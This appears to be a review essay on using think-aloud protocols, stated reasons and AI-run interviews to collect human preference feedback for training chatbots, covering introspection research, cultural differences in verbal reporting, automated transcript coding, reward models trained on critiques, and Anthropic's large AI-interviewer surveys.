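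*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gave reasons to distrust people's explanations of their own behavior. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

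Another of their experiments is closer to rating a chatbot. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Those who saw the cold version found these features irritating and said the features had made them dislike him, when their dislike of him had actually caused the irritation. Similarly, an annotator who enjoys a reply's friendly tone might rate it as more accurate and sincerely explain that they liked it for its accuracy.

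Nisbett and Wilson think people often explain themselves with a plausible theory instead of a memory. When they asked how a passage from a novel had affected readers, people who hadn't read the passage predicted almost the same effects as those who had, and both groups were wrong. They caution that some shoppers in another experiment may have denied the effect of an item's position to avoid looking silly, and that the experiments don't show what people could report if interrupted in mid-thought.

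Ericsson and Simon reply that the experimenters asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. Participants had to explain causes after the event, and some had to say how they would have behaved under other conditions, which they could not have remembered. This is a good defence of thinking aloud, though Ericsson and Simon admit that nobody had yet tested their theory on these tasks. It also limits what the method can establish. A shopper thinking aloud might have said "this one feels softer", which would have accurately reported a thought but not the cause of the choice. Developers can use transcripts to learn what annotators noticed, but to find out what caused a preference, they need to change one feature of a reply, such as its tone, and see whether the choices change.

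A developer can't easily screen out invented reasons. In Wu's experiment, the explanations people gave for choices they had never made were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write.

### Effects of talking on the task

*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on performance (r = −0.03), but asking people to describe or explain their thoughts improved it. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. The difference between the two instructions matches the prediction of Ericsson's own theory, which he was testing.

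These studies measured performance, so their findings may not apply to preferences, which have no correct answer. If asking annotators "why?" makes them examine the advice in a reply more carefully, their choices may be better considered but less like those of a user who skims. Even neutral thinking aloud could shift preferences without affecting puzzle scores. A developer could test this by randomly assigning annotators to think aloud or stay silent and comparing their choices.

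People can think aloud during a task (the concurrent version) or work silently and recall their thoughts afterwards, often while watching a recording of their screen (the retrospective version). Talking afterwards avoids any effect on the choices they make during the task. *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests* (Hertzum, 2024) combined 29 studies that compared the two versions in tests of websites, games and other software. People completed about as many tasks either way, and the two versions revealed similar numbers of problems with the software.

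Talking during the tasks made them take 0.43 standard deviations longer. Retrospective sessions produced more explanations and suggestions but could take much longer overall, averaging 87 minutes instead of 50 in one study of a healthcare system. Recall was fairly accurate when people spoke soon after the task. In one experiment, 88% of the screen elements people mentioned matched an eye-tracking record of where they had looked, and only 3% were things they hadn't looked at. However, this experiment tested memory for what people saw, which is easier to check than memory for why they liked it.

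Reading a long reply while talking is awkward, so a retrospective think-aloud may suit chatbot feedback better. Annotators could silently choose between two replies, then talk through both while they are still on screen.

Companies often depart from the classic rules. According to *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry*, an international survey of user-experience professionals, most of them ask participants questions during sessions, have them talk about particular things, and skip the practice task. Hertzum points out that designers want to know why people behave as they do and how they feel, which neutral prompts may not reveal. Developers who only want ideas for improving a chatbot can reasonably depart from the rules too, but if they want to train on participants' choices, they should collect those choices before asking any probing questions.

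### Cognitive interviewing

Researchers also use thinking aloud to find questions that people misread, a method called cognitive interviewing. A few people think aloud as they answer a draft questionnaire, and the interviewer asks what they took each question to mean. Such probing does less harm here because the researcher is testing the questions and won't use the answers as data.

*EmpathiSEr* (2025), a project to measure empathy in software engineering, tested its questionnaire on six software practitioners, who explained how they understood each statement and whether it matched their experience at work. They thought it important to understand other people's difficulties, but preferred recognising someone's perspective to putting themselves emotionally in that person's place. The researchers removed the statements that most of the six found unclear or hard to relate to. In *Quality of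 explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), five students gave the same kind of feedback on an Italian questionnaire about explanations of AI systems, which led to only minor changes.

A small round of think-aloud interviews is likely to find common misreadings but miss rare ones. With five interviewees, the chance that at least one misreads a question is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if 30% of people misread it, but only 23% if 5% do. That 5% could include most speakers of a minority language, so a developer needs a separate round of interviews in each language and with any group likely to read the question differently.

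For a question such as "Which reply is more helpful?", five interviews per language would probably reveal the most common interpretations that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. The interviews would cost very little compared with collecting thousands of answers to a question that people understand differently.

### Automatic coding of 4,947 trials

Classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants because transcribing and coding speech takes a long time. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both steps in what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment. They recruited 700 people through Prolific and assigned 640 to think aloud and 60 to a control group that was not instructed to talk.

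Participants played the Game of 24, in which they add, subtract, multiply and divide four numbers to make 24. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Every 20 seconds, software checked for a voice and told quiet participants to talk more. The session took a median of 34 minutes and paid $6.35, plus ten cents for each solved problem.

Whisper transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a search graph, a diagram of the possibilities the person considered. Each point in the graph is a set of available numbers, and each line is an operation. For example, someone who starts with 1, 2, 3 and 4 might say, "Four plus three is seven... no. Three times four is twelve, times two is twenty-four, times one." Their graph would have a dead end at {1, 2, 7} and a successful path through {1, 2, 12} and {1, 24} to {24}. The researchers gave the model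 ten transcripts they had coded as examples. Software checked each graph for impossible steps and returned any faulty graph to the model for correction, up to five times.

The researchers dropped 1,240 of the 6,400 trials (19%) because the person had said nothing relevant, and another 213 for other reasons, including 174 from people who had already had at least half their trials excluded. This left 4,947 trials from 541 people, so even with automatic reminders, about 15% of the people who were supposed to think aloud contributed nothing to the analysis. In feedback from many countries, these losses might be concentrated in certain groups, since culture can affect how readily people talk while thinking.

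Two of the researchers each coded the same 50 trials, which took them an average of eight and a quarter hours. At that rate, the full set would have taken 816 hours, or about 20 working weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded it in under two hours for $74. That is less than 2% of the roughly $4,000 that participants received in base pay, so the main cost of such a study is now paying participants.

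Wurgaft and colleagues compared the graphs produced by models and human coders by counting the changes needed to turn one graph into another. All seven models agreed with the humans significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results overlapped a good deal with the human range. That model dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

The choice of model also affected some findings. In Claude's graphs, people solved 65% of problems when they set one intermediate goal and 53% when they set none. In graphs from two other models, patterns of this kind were weaker or not statistically significant. Those models made more coding errors, so Claude's graphs may well be more accurate, but a researcher who had used only one of the other models might have reported a different result. Researchers who code feedback automatically should rerun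 at least part of the analysis with a second model.

People thinking aloud solved 49% of the problems and the control group solved 53% of the same ones, a difference close to statistical significance (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud also slowed people down, from an average of 117.7 seconds to 125.1. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking didn't change how people approached them. But the control group had only 60 people, so thinking aloud may still have reduced accuracy slightly.

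The participants were all fluent English speakers in the US, solving problems with right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can code value judgments, or speech in other languages, equally well. Arithmetic makes the coding easier to check, because software can detect when the model has coded a step that uses a number the person didn't have. No such rule can detect when a model has coded a remark about respect as one about politeness. Even in this simple game, the coding scheme couldn't represent thoughts like "There has to be some multiplication here".

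A developer could check automatic coding of feedback by having native speakers code a sample from every language, then comparing, within each language, how closely the model agrees with the speakers and how closely the speakers agree with each other. Good average agreement across languages could hide poor coding of a less common one.

### Transcription errors

Mistakes can enter before coding begins. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

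word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words)/words actually spoken

If an annotator says "it's not too blunt for me" and the transcription software drops "not", one of six words is missing, an error rate of 17%. Dropping an "um" from another six-word sentence would give the same rate, but dropping "not" reverses the annotator's recorded opinion.

Speech recognition tends to be worse for accents and languages that are rare in a system's training data, and these uneven errors can look like cultural differences. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two groups mention warmth, but transcription errors hide 5% of these remarks in one group and 20% in the other. In the coded data, the rates will be 28.5% and 24%. Collecting more recordings would only make this false difference look more certain.

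Wurgaft and colleagues don't report Whisper's error rate, and their participants' accents would not have covered those of most of the world's English speakers. Average error rates for a language aren't enough to estimate accuracy on think-aloud recordings, because they often come from people reading prepared sentences, while people thinking aloud mumble, restart and switch languages. A developer needs to transcribe a sample by hand for each accent and language in the study, and separately count the errors that change how a passage is coded and those that don't.

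Whisper also makes errors during silence, sometimes writing "Thank you" when nobody is speaking. Wurgaft and colleagues removed transcripts that consisted only of such phrases. In a study of chatbot replies, an automated coding system might count these phrases as approval if they are not removed.

### Learning from stated reasons

Reasons can be used in training in several ways, and most experiments so far have used written ones. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), a person wrote feedback on a summary, and the model produced many revisions in response. The researchers kept the revision most similar to the feedback and trained the model to write it from the original request. With only 100 comments, this method brought a version of GPT-3 to roughly human-level summarising.

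Much of the benefit may come from revising, even without feedback. In the follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), evaluators preferred the revised summary to the original 63.9% of the time when the model had seen a comment, and 59.4% of the time when it had tried to improve the summary without one. Each figure is uncertain by about two points, so the comments added only a modest amount.

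In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), ten people gave 20 rounds of feedback on a robot's movements, either by choosing between two movements or by describing how one should change. They rated the robot's selected movement higher when the robot had learned from descriptions than when it had learned from choices. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) reports that adding a written reason to each preference pair raised a model's win rate by 8–9% with the same amount of data.

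More recently, researchers have trained generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Because there are only two options, such a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of the correct choices by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a flawed critique. Training that rewards only the choice also reinforces these critiques.

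Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for critiques that resemble a human's. A language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures how far they overlap. The reward model gets 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a correct one, and a bonus if the choice is correct and the overlap is high enough. A second model learns to predict the bonus for comparisons without a human critique. Average accuracy over seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints a higher figure, 64.8%, because its average leaves out one test.)

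Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, make fuller use of the comments by turning each one into a checklist. For the blunt reply, the list might include "ignores the user's panic" and "doesn't say how much to practise". A checking model then scores the reward model's critique:

score = 2m/(2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points that the critique covers correctly, u the number it misses and e the number it gets wrong. A critique with three correct points, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong point costs more than a missing one. The researchers used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques to learn how to write these checklists, then applied the method to another 48,000 that had only choices. They also reran the January method on their own data. These are the average accuracies over seven tests:

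| Starting model | Choices only | Wang and colleagues' method | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.3% | 69.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 70.3% |

The checklists added about three points, while the earlier method added almost nothing in this rerun. A chatbot trained with the new reward model also did better than the alternatives on three tests of instruction-following and general quality. So the reasons people give can contain information that their choices don't, but the benefit depends heavily on how training uses them.

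Both experiments took their human critiques from HelpSteer3, whose annotators had to write in English. They also gave credit for a critique only when the reward model made the officially correct choice. If most annotators prefer the sympathetic reply, a critique that leads the model to choose the blunt one gets no credit, however good its reasons. Training a model to give reasons this way helps it predict the majority's choice but doesn't preserve the minority's view.

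No study seems to have trained an agent on think-aloud transcripts. They would be harder to use than typed reasons, because people voice thoughts that they later reject. Someone may praise a blunt reply's honesty but then choose a sympathetic one, and the software would have to infer whether honesty still mattered to them. A first experiment could train three otherwise identical reward models, one on choices alone, one on choices with typed reasons and one on choices with transcripts, and test which best predicts the same annotators' later choices.

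## How culture affects thinking aloud

Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance in the 94 studies that Fox, Ericsson and Best combined. But it could still harm some people's performance, and few researchers have looked for differences between cultures. Güss reports in *What Is Going Through Your Mind?* (2018) that a search of a psychology database found about 500 entries for "thinking aloud", but only six journal articles that combined that term or "verbal protocol" with culture.

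Such a difference would affect training. Suppose 90% of a group prefer the sympathetic reply to the panicking presenter, but thinking aloud distracts them so much that only 75% choose it. The reward gap that fits their choices falls from 2.2 to 1.1, so the group's preference looks half as strong as it is.

### Kim's reasoning experiments

*We Talk, Therefore We Think?* (Kim, 2002) reports three experiments on whether talking affects reasoning differently in people from different cultural backgrounds. Western philosophers since Plato have often described thought as a kind of inner speech, while Buddhist and Taoist teachers have linked clear thinking with silence. Kim adds that both traditions contain both ideas but differ in which one dominates.

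The participants were European American and East Asian American students at two Californian universities, all native English speakers. They worked on hard items from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which each problem is a grid of abstract figures with one missing. In Study 1, 75 students tried 20 problems, and about half of the students were told to think aloud. In Study 2, 45 students worked on ten problems in silence and then ten while thinking aloud. In Study 3, students again began in silence, and in the second half 42 thought aloud while 44 did something else.

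The table shows the average number of correct answers. The last column divides the change by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Study | Group | Silent | Thinking aloud | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (out of 20) | East Asian American | 12.4 | 9.2 | −0.91 |
| | European American | 9.4 | 9.8 | +0.13 |
| 2 (out of 10) | East Asian American | 5.3 | 4.5 | −0.39 |
| | European American | 3.3 | 4.2 | +0.36 |
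| 3 (out of 10) | East Asian American | 6.2 | 4.7 | −0.69 |
| | European American | 4.9 | 5.3 | +0.22 |

The East Asian Americans did significantly worse when talking in all three studies. The European Americans did about the same whether or not they talked in two of the studies, and significantly better when talking in Study 2, perhaps because they had already practised on ten problems.

These estimates are rough. Study 1 had 17 East Asian Americans in each condition, so the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 standard deviations. East Asian Americans also scored higher than the other group when silent in every study, and talking brought the two groups roughly level. Talking may therefore hurt strong solvers more than weak ones, whatever their background.

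Embarrassment is a less likely explanation. Kim left participants alone with a tape recorder, and in Study 1 the East Asian Americans who talked didn't report feeling more nervous than anyone else.

In Study 2, participants also rated how far they agreed with statements such as "talking clarifies thinking". European Americans agreed more, averaging 5.1 on an eight-point scale compared with 4.5 for the other group. People who agreed more also tended to do better when talking (r = 0.39). Part of this correlation comes from the difference between the groups, but Kim's figures imply a correlation of about 0.30 within the groups. Answers to the belief questions were also inconsistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.24 where researchers usually want at least 0.7, so the questions may not measure a single belief. The correlation also can't show that beliefs cause the effect.

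To find out why talking affected the groups differently, Kim had the other 44 students in Study 3 recite the alphabet while they worked. Reciting blocks inner speech, so it should hurt people who reason in words, while thinking aloud should hurt people who first have to translate their thoughts into words. Reciting lowered European Americans' scores by 1.3 correct answers out of ten and East Asian Americans' scores by 0.4. The difference between those drops was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the evidence that East Asian Americans relied less on inner speech is only suggestive.

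### Difficult tasks and stress hormones

If turning thoughts into words takes effort, it should interfere most with problems that are already hard. *Culture and the Cognitive and Neuroendocrine Responses to Speech* (Kim, 2008) tested this by varying the difficulty. The first experiment compared 18 European American students with 18 students visiting from Taiwan and Japan, who spoke in their native languages. On a hard pattern-matching game, talking lowered the visitors' average score from 2.3 to 1.8 out of five. On an easy version, both groups got nearly everything right whether or not they talked, so the scores could hardly have shown any harm.

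The second experiment avoided this issue by measuring time. The 67 participants, all native English speakers, had to solve each problem before they could move on. On five hard problems, talking added 2.3 minutes for East Asian Americans and 0.8 minutes for European Americans. On ten easy problems, it added less than half a minute for both groups.

The third experiment used only hard problems and measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, in saliva from 51 students. Talking made no significant difference to the cortisol levels of East Asian Americans, though Kim had expected it to raise them. European Americans who talked had lower levels half an hour after the task began than those who stayed silent, so talking may have relaxed them.

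This time, talking didn't significantly reduce East Asian Americans' scores either (5.5 out of ten, compared with 6.3 in silence). Kim suggests this sample was more assimilated, because it included people whose parents were born in the US. Among those with immigrant parents, the students who talked scored 1.75 points lower than those who didn't, while students from later generations averaged 6.0 either way. With only about ten people in each subgroup, this difference between generations could easily be due to chance. But if Kim is right, "Asian American" is too broad a category to predict who will find thinking aloud difficult.

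Kim expects the cultural difference to be smaller on tasks that people mostly do in words, such as mental arithmetic. The Game of 24, which Wurgaft and colleagues used, would then be a poor test for it. Talking might also disrupt judgments of chatbot replies less than judgments of a robot's movements, because the replies are already in words, but none of these experiments asked people for a preference.

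### Stating a choice

In *Express Yourself*, Kim and Sherman (2007) studied what happens when people state a choice instead of keeping it to themselves. They first asked students what speech and language are for. Of 53 European Americans, 80% mentioned expressing inner thoughts or feelings, compared with 31% of 44 students in Korea. The students in Korea more often mentioned communicating with others. In a second survey, European Americans reported expressing themselves more than East Asian Americans did.

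In the first of two experiments, 90 students in California tried four pens and picked a favourite. Some wrote their choice down, and the rest only remembered it. The experimenter then claimed to have run out of every pen but one, which was the least popular in an earlier test, and asked the students to rate it from 1 to 8. The second experiment repeated this with another 90 students.

| Group | Experiment | Wrote choice down | Kept choice private |
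|---|---|---|---|
| European American | First | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| | Second | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| East Asian American | First | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| | Second | 5.3 | 5.1 |

European Americans rated the pen they hadn't chosen about a point lower after writing down their choice. Writing it down made no significant difference to East Asian Americans' ratings. In the second experiment, the effect appeared in people who said they often express themselves but not in those who said they seldom do. A developer worried about this effect could therefore ask annotators how often they express themselves instead of guessing from their ethnicity.

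Preference training uses annotators' stated choices as data. Stating a choice may change what people say next, though the pen experiments don't show that it changes which option they pick, because everyone chose before writing anything down. If clicking works like writing, expressive annotators who pick a reply and then say how much better it is would report a wider gap between the replies, which an analyst could mistake for a stronger preference. Thinking aloud could cause the same problem before the choice is made, since an annotator who says "I like this one" after the first reply may read the second more harshly.

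The effect may be smaller when annotators choose between chatbot replies. Clicking on a reply is a weaker commitment than writing an answer, and the students were rating a pen they expected to keep instead of their favourite. A developer could test this by randomly varying whether annotators rate the replies before or after choosing one.

### Thinking aloud in usability tests

Most of what researchers know about thinking aloud in front of another person comes from usability tests, in which a moderator watches someone try out a product. *Cultural Cognition in the Thinking-Aloud Method for Usability Evaluation* (Clemmensen, Hertzum and colleagues, 2008) identifies four parts of a test that culture can alter: the instructions and tasks, what the user says, how the evaluator interprets the user, and the relationship between the two. A study that asked annotators to talk about chatbot replies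 would have the same four parts.

Clemmensen, Shi and colleagues observed 52 hours of testing at seven companies in Denmark, China and India (*Cultural Usability Tests*, 2007). Five of the companies seem to have been in China and one each in Denmark and India, so an apparent difference between countries may only be a difference between companies.

Instructions and tasks varied even within one country. One Chinese moderator thought that a detailed protocol would make users nervous, while another read the tasks out so that everyone got the same instructions. The Indian moderators began each task with a scenario. In many Asian countries it is impolite to tell someone that their design is poor, according to Oyugi, Dunckley and Smith in *Evaluation Methods and Cultural Differences*. They describe Chavan's "Bollywood method", which places the task in a dramatic, film-like plot to make users less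 inhibited. A developer could ask which reply an annotator would pass on to a nervous cousin, so that criticising a reply feels less like criticising the company. The answers may not match annotators' own preferences, though, because someone who wants blunt advice may still choose a sympathetic reply for the cousin.

Users also differed in how much they said while working. Indian users talked readily, with reminders such as "keep talking". Chinese users often worked in silence and explained themselves afterwards. One said nothing for perhaps a minute or more while the moderator took notes. Culture may not fully explain the silence. Another silent user finished each task in two to five seconds, which left little time to talk, and one moderator saw no reason to disturb people who were taking the right steps.

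An evaluator has to interpret such silences, which could mean concentration, confusion or polite disapproval. Evaluators' reactions to a user can also affect what they record. At the Danish company, observers behind a one-way screen praised a user who resembled them in age, gender and job, and made insulting remarks about an older woman. Observers who dismiss a speaker will probably write down less of what she says. Evaluators and users may also disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Non-Universal Usability?*, Frandsen-Thorlacius, Hornbæk and colleagues (2009) found that Chinese and Danish users understood usability differently.

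Status affects the relationship between user and moderator. Indian moderators told Clemmensen and colleagues that a senior moderator could frighten a young person with a traditional background. A woman from a traditional family would need either a female moderator or a male relative in the room, and the relative might well affect what she said.

Moderators can also suggest the opinions that users express. When a Chinese user admitted to missing part of a screen, the moderator asked whether that meant the designers shouldn't have put it there. The user agreed and suggested making that part flash. A report could list its placement as the user's complaint, although the moderator raised it first.

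Some studies have compared evaluators from the user's own culture with outsiders. *Cross cultural usability testing* (Clemmensen and Goyal, 2006) reports that, in Denmark, users thought aloud most and tests turned up the most problems when both user and evaluator were local. Oyugi and colleagues describe an experiment by Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones in which Indian participants found more problems and made more suggestions with an Indian interviewer than with an Anglo-American one. *An Empirical Study of Thinking Aloud Usability Testing from a Cultural Perspective* (Shi, 2010) found that the evaluator's culture had some influence on tests, but that this differed between Western and East Asian users. Developers therefore can't assume that a local evaluator helps equally everywhere.

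### Evidence from India, Kenya and elsewhere

Oyugi and colleagues also compared three methods with British and Indian users. All 30 people were living in the UK, and the same Indian evaluator ran every session. Five people from each group gave an interview after using two websites, five thought aloud while using them, and five thought aloud while the evaluator asked further questions. The researchers counted each person's useful comments:

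| Method | British average | Indian average |
|---|---|---|
| Interview afterwards | 16 | 13 |
| Thinking aloud | 29 | 26 |
| Thinking aloud with questions | 52 | 34 |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. Simple thinking aloud worked almost as well with Indian users as with British ones. Asking questions produced the widest gap between the two groups, but it also drew more comments from Indian users than either of the other methods did. A developer who wants ideas for improving a chatbot in India might therefore ask questions. Questions are riskier for comparing India with Britain, because the extra British comments may only show that British users respond more to being asked.

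Oyugi and colleagues also tested five Kenyan and five British users, using a method with questions at each step of a task. They conclude that established Western methods are less effective with users from other cultures, but five people are too few to establish much about Kenyan users in general.

All of these sessions were in English. Thinking aloud in a second language could be harder for anyone, because looking for words takes attention away from the task. This difficulty can't explain Kim's results, since Kim's participants spoke their native languages. Annotators working in a second language might therefore face both this difficulty and the one Kim found.

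A person's native language isn't always the best choice for thinking aloud. Güss describes a study in which more than 500 people in Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the US thought aloud during computer simulations, such as commanding a fire brigade. The researchers encouraged people to use whichever language was most comfortable, and Indians and Filipinos often spoke English. Students in each country transcribed and coded the recordings. The study shows that thinking aloud is a practical method well beyond Europe and East Asia. But because everyone thought aloud, it can't show whether talking changed people's decisions.

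### How strong the evidence is

Kim's findings are plausible and fairly consistent, but they come from one researcher's experiments on small groups of students. Effects found in small samples often shrink when other researchers repeat the work with more people. Kim's largest experiment had 86 people, but a study needs about 500, or 125 in each of its four conditions, to reliably detect that talking hurts one group's performance half a standard deviation more than another's.

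The 94-study average, a drop of about 0.06 standard deviations, is consistent with Kim's findings. Talking would produce the same average if it lowered scores by 0.6 standard deviations in a tenth of participants and had no effect on the rest.

A division between East and West doesn't predict well who will have trouble thinking aloud. After their field study, Clemmensen and colleagues recommended asking Chinese users direct, frank questions and asking both Danish and Indian users indirect ones. They also suggested balancing traditional, rural users with modern, urban ones within each country. A developer who interviews only English-speaking graduates in Delhi would learn little about how a farmer in Assam talks to a stranger.

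### Alternatives to talking during the task

The safest change is to let annotators choose in silence and talk afterwards, so that talking can't affect the choice. Many of the Chinese users in the field study worked this way without being told to. Annotators may give less detail this way, since interviews afterwards produced only about half as many comments as thinking aloud in both of Oyugi and colleagues' groups. But those users had to remember a whole session, which is harder than recalling a single comparison.

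Annotators can also write their reasons. This gives people working in a second language time to find their words, and nobody has to speak in front of a stranger. But it excludes people who can't write comfortably, and the effects of writing also differ between cultures. The pen experiments used written choices, and Kim also cites a 2007 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which writing a letter to supportive friends or relatives lowered stress hormones in European Americans but not in Asian Americans.

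Two annotators could instead discuss the replies with each other. Kim points out that East Asian students who are quiet in class may talk as much as anyone else when they are with friends. This is only indirect evidence for paired discussion, and it supports pairing friends more than it supports pairing strangers. If one person is older or more senior, the other may simply agree, so each should record a choice privately before they talk.

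The most direct evidence supports using a moderator who shares the annotator's language and background, at least for getting people to say more. But saying more doesn't necessarily make feedback more accurate, and Indian users still gave an Indian evaluator fewer comments than British users did. The field study suggests that developers should consider age and gender as well as nationality when matching moderators to annotators, though this makes suitable moderators harder to find and more expensive.

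Using a different method in each country would make the results hard to compare, unless the developer also includes a group in every country that chooses without thinking aloud. If this silent group chooses differently from the people who think aloud, the developer can train on the silent group's choices and use the transcripts only for ideas. With about 100 people in each group, the developer would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference if 90% of the silent group but only 75% of those thinking aloud chose the sympathetic reply.

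## Interviews conducted by AI

Moderators who share annotators' language and background can help them say more, but a worldwide study would need hundreds of moderators. An AI interviewer is a language model that asks questions and adapts its follow-ups to the answers. It can hold thousands of conversations at once in dozens of languages, but it doesn't share the annotators' backgrounds, and any flaw in how it interviews will recur in every conversation.

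### From plan to coded transcript

Researchers start with a plan that sets out the study's goals and the questions every respondent should answer. Anthropic says its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, uses its Claude model to draft the plan, which researchers then edit. During the interview, the model receives the plan and the conversation so far, then writes the next message in the respondent's language. This may be a planned question or a follow-up to the last answer. Afterwards, a model codes each transcript by choosing labels from a list.

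Suppose a market trader in Kenya tells an AI interviewer that she wants shorter replies from her chatbot. A written survey would record that preference, but the interviewer asks what goes wrong with the long replies. She explains that she reads them between customers and reads English slowly, so she gets lost in the friendly opening sentences. When the interviewer asks what a good reply would look like, she says she'd like it in Swahili, and then she wouldn't mind the length. A developer might have trained the chatbot to be blunt if they had only her first answer.

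A follow-up question can also check how an answer was coded while the respondent is still there. In the experiment in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, after naming the country's most important problem, some respondents saw the category the model had chosen and said whether it was right. If they said no, or the model found no category, they picked from a list. This should catch some misreadings, but people who tend to agree with any statement may also accept a wrong label.

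### A test with 1,250 workers

Anthropic (2025) first tried its AI interviewer on 1,250 people from crowdwork platforms, all of whom had another main job. They were a general sample of 1,000 people, 125 scientists, and 125 people in creative work, mostly writers and visual artists. Each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes and covered the person's use of AI at work. In the general sample, 69% mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, a subject that a fixed questionnaire could easily have left out.

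Longer answers may still be inaccurate. Of the participants, 65% said AI mainly helped them with tasks at work, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the split was almost even, with 47% helping with tasks and 49% doing them. This gap doesn't prove that the participants were wrong, because the records came from different people, who may also have reworked Claude's output after the chat.

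When Anthropic surveyed participants after their interviews, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% gave similar ratings for how well the conversation captured their thoughts. These figures probably exclude people who quit partway. People can also approve of an inaccurate account of their views, as Wu's participants did when they defended choices they had never made.

Anthropic published the interview transcripts with the participants' consent. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) then showed that AI agents could re-identify scientists from their interviews. The details that make an interview informative, such as an unusual research project, also narrow down who the participant could be.

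### The December 2025 interviews

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the 80,508 people who did, in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they had last used AI for, what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step towards that. Then it asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against their vision or values.

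Follow-up questions often changed people's answers to the magic-wand question. Many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would allow them to do, they talked about their lives outside work. An office worker in Colombia described cooking with her mother in the time AI had saved her.

Claude gave each person a single label for their main hope. The most common were professional excellence (18.8%), personal transformation (13.7%), life management (13.5%) and time freedom (11.1%). Each person could have several labels for their concerns, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average. The most common were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). About 11% of people had no concerns.

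The lists of hopes and concerns aren't comparable, because each person was counted under only one main hope but could be counted under several concerns. Anthropic also had Claude look for certain benefits anywhere in the interview, which shows how much the single label leaves out. Learning was the main hope of 8.4% of people, but 33% mentioned it as a benefit. For saving time, the figures were 11% and 50%. The categories differ slightly, and people can mention a benefit without wanting it most, but a developer who saw only the list of main hopes would badly underestimate how many people use AI to learn.

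An essay on the study, *What do you want from AI?*, cites quality checks from its appendix in which 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. The lower figure for concerns might mean that people got tired, or it might mostly reflect people who had no concerns to describe.

Claude can still mislabel a substantive answer. In a different study of conversations between users and Claude, Anthropic found that Claude's labels agreed with a human's 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the question. Even if Claude labeled the interviews equally well, labeling errors could account for a difference of a few percentage points between regions, particularly if accuracy varies by language.

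### Regional differences

Claude also rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted 5 or more as positive. By this measure, 67% of people were positive. Anthropic labels the remaining third "negative" in its regional chart, but that group seems to include neutral ratings.

| Region | Respondents | Not positive about AI | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
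| North America | about 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| Western Europe | about 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| East Asia | about 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | about 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| South Asia | about 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | about 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |

Hopes and fears also varied by region. In East Asia, 19% of people mainly wanted personal transformation and 15% financial independence, the highest shares of any region. Only 7% there worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 17% in Western Europe. Learning was the main hope of 13% in South Asia and 8% worldwide. These differences could help a developer decide what to improve in each region, but they are poor guides to what any one person wants, since about four in five East Asian respondents had a main hope other than personal transformation.

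Claude assigned the 1-to-7 ratings, so respondents' habits with rating scales can't explain the regional gaps, but their habits of speech might. If people in one country express mild approval more warmly than people in another, Claude could give them a higher score for the same opinion.

### Who answered, and in what order

About 29% of the respondents were from North America, which has about 5% of the world's population. Only about 2.5% were from Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15%. Weighting the responses by population would correct these proportions but would only slightly change the overall share of positive respondents, because that share was between 64% and 76% in every region.

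A more serious problem is that everyone interviewed already used Claude and had chosen to take part. Two thousand people are enough to estimate the views of willing Claude users in Sub-Saharan Africa to within about two percentage points. But those users are probably less typical of people in their region than American Claude users are of Americans.

The interviewer always asked about hopes first, which may have put people in a positive mood. It then asked about concerns by referring back to those hopes. This could exaggerate one of Anthropic's main findings, that hopes and fears go together in the same person. For example, people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear depending on it.

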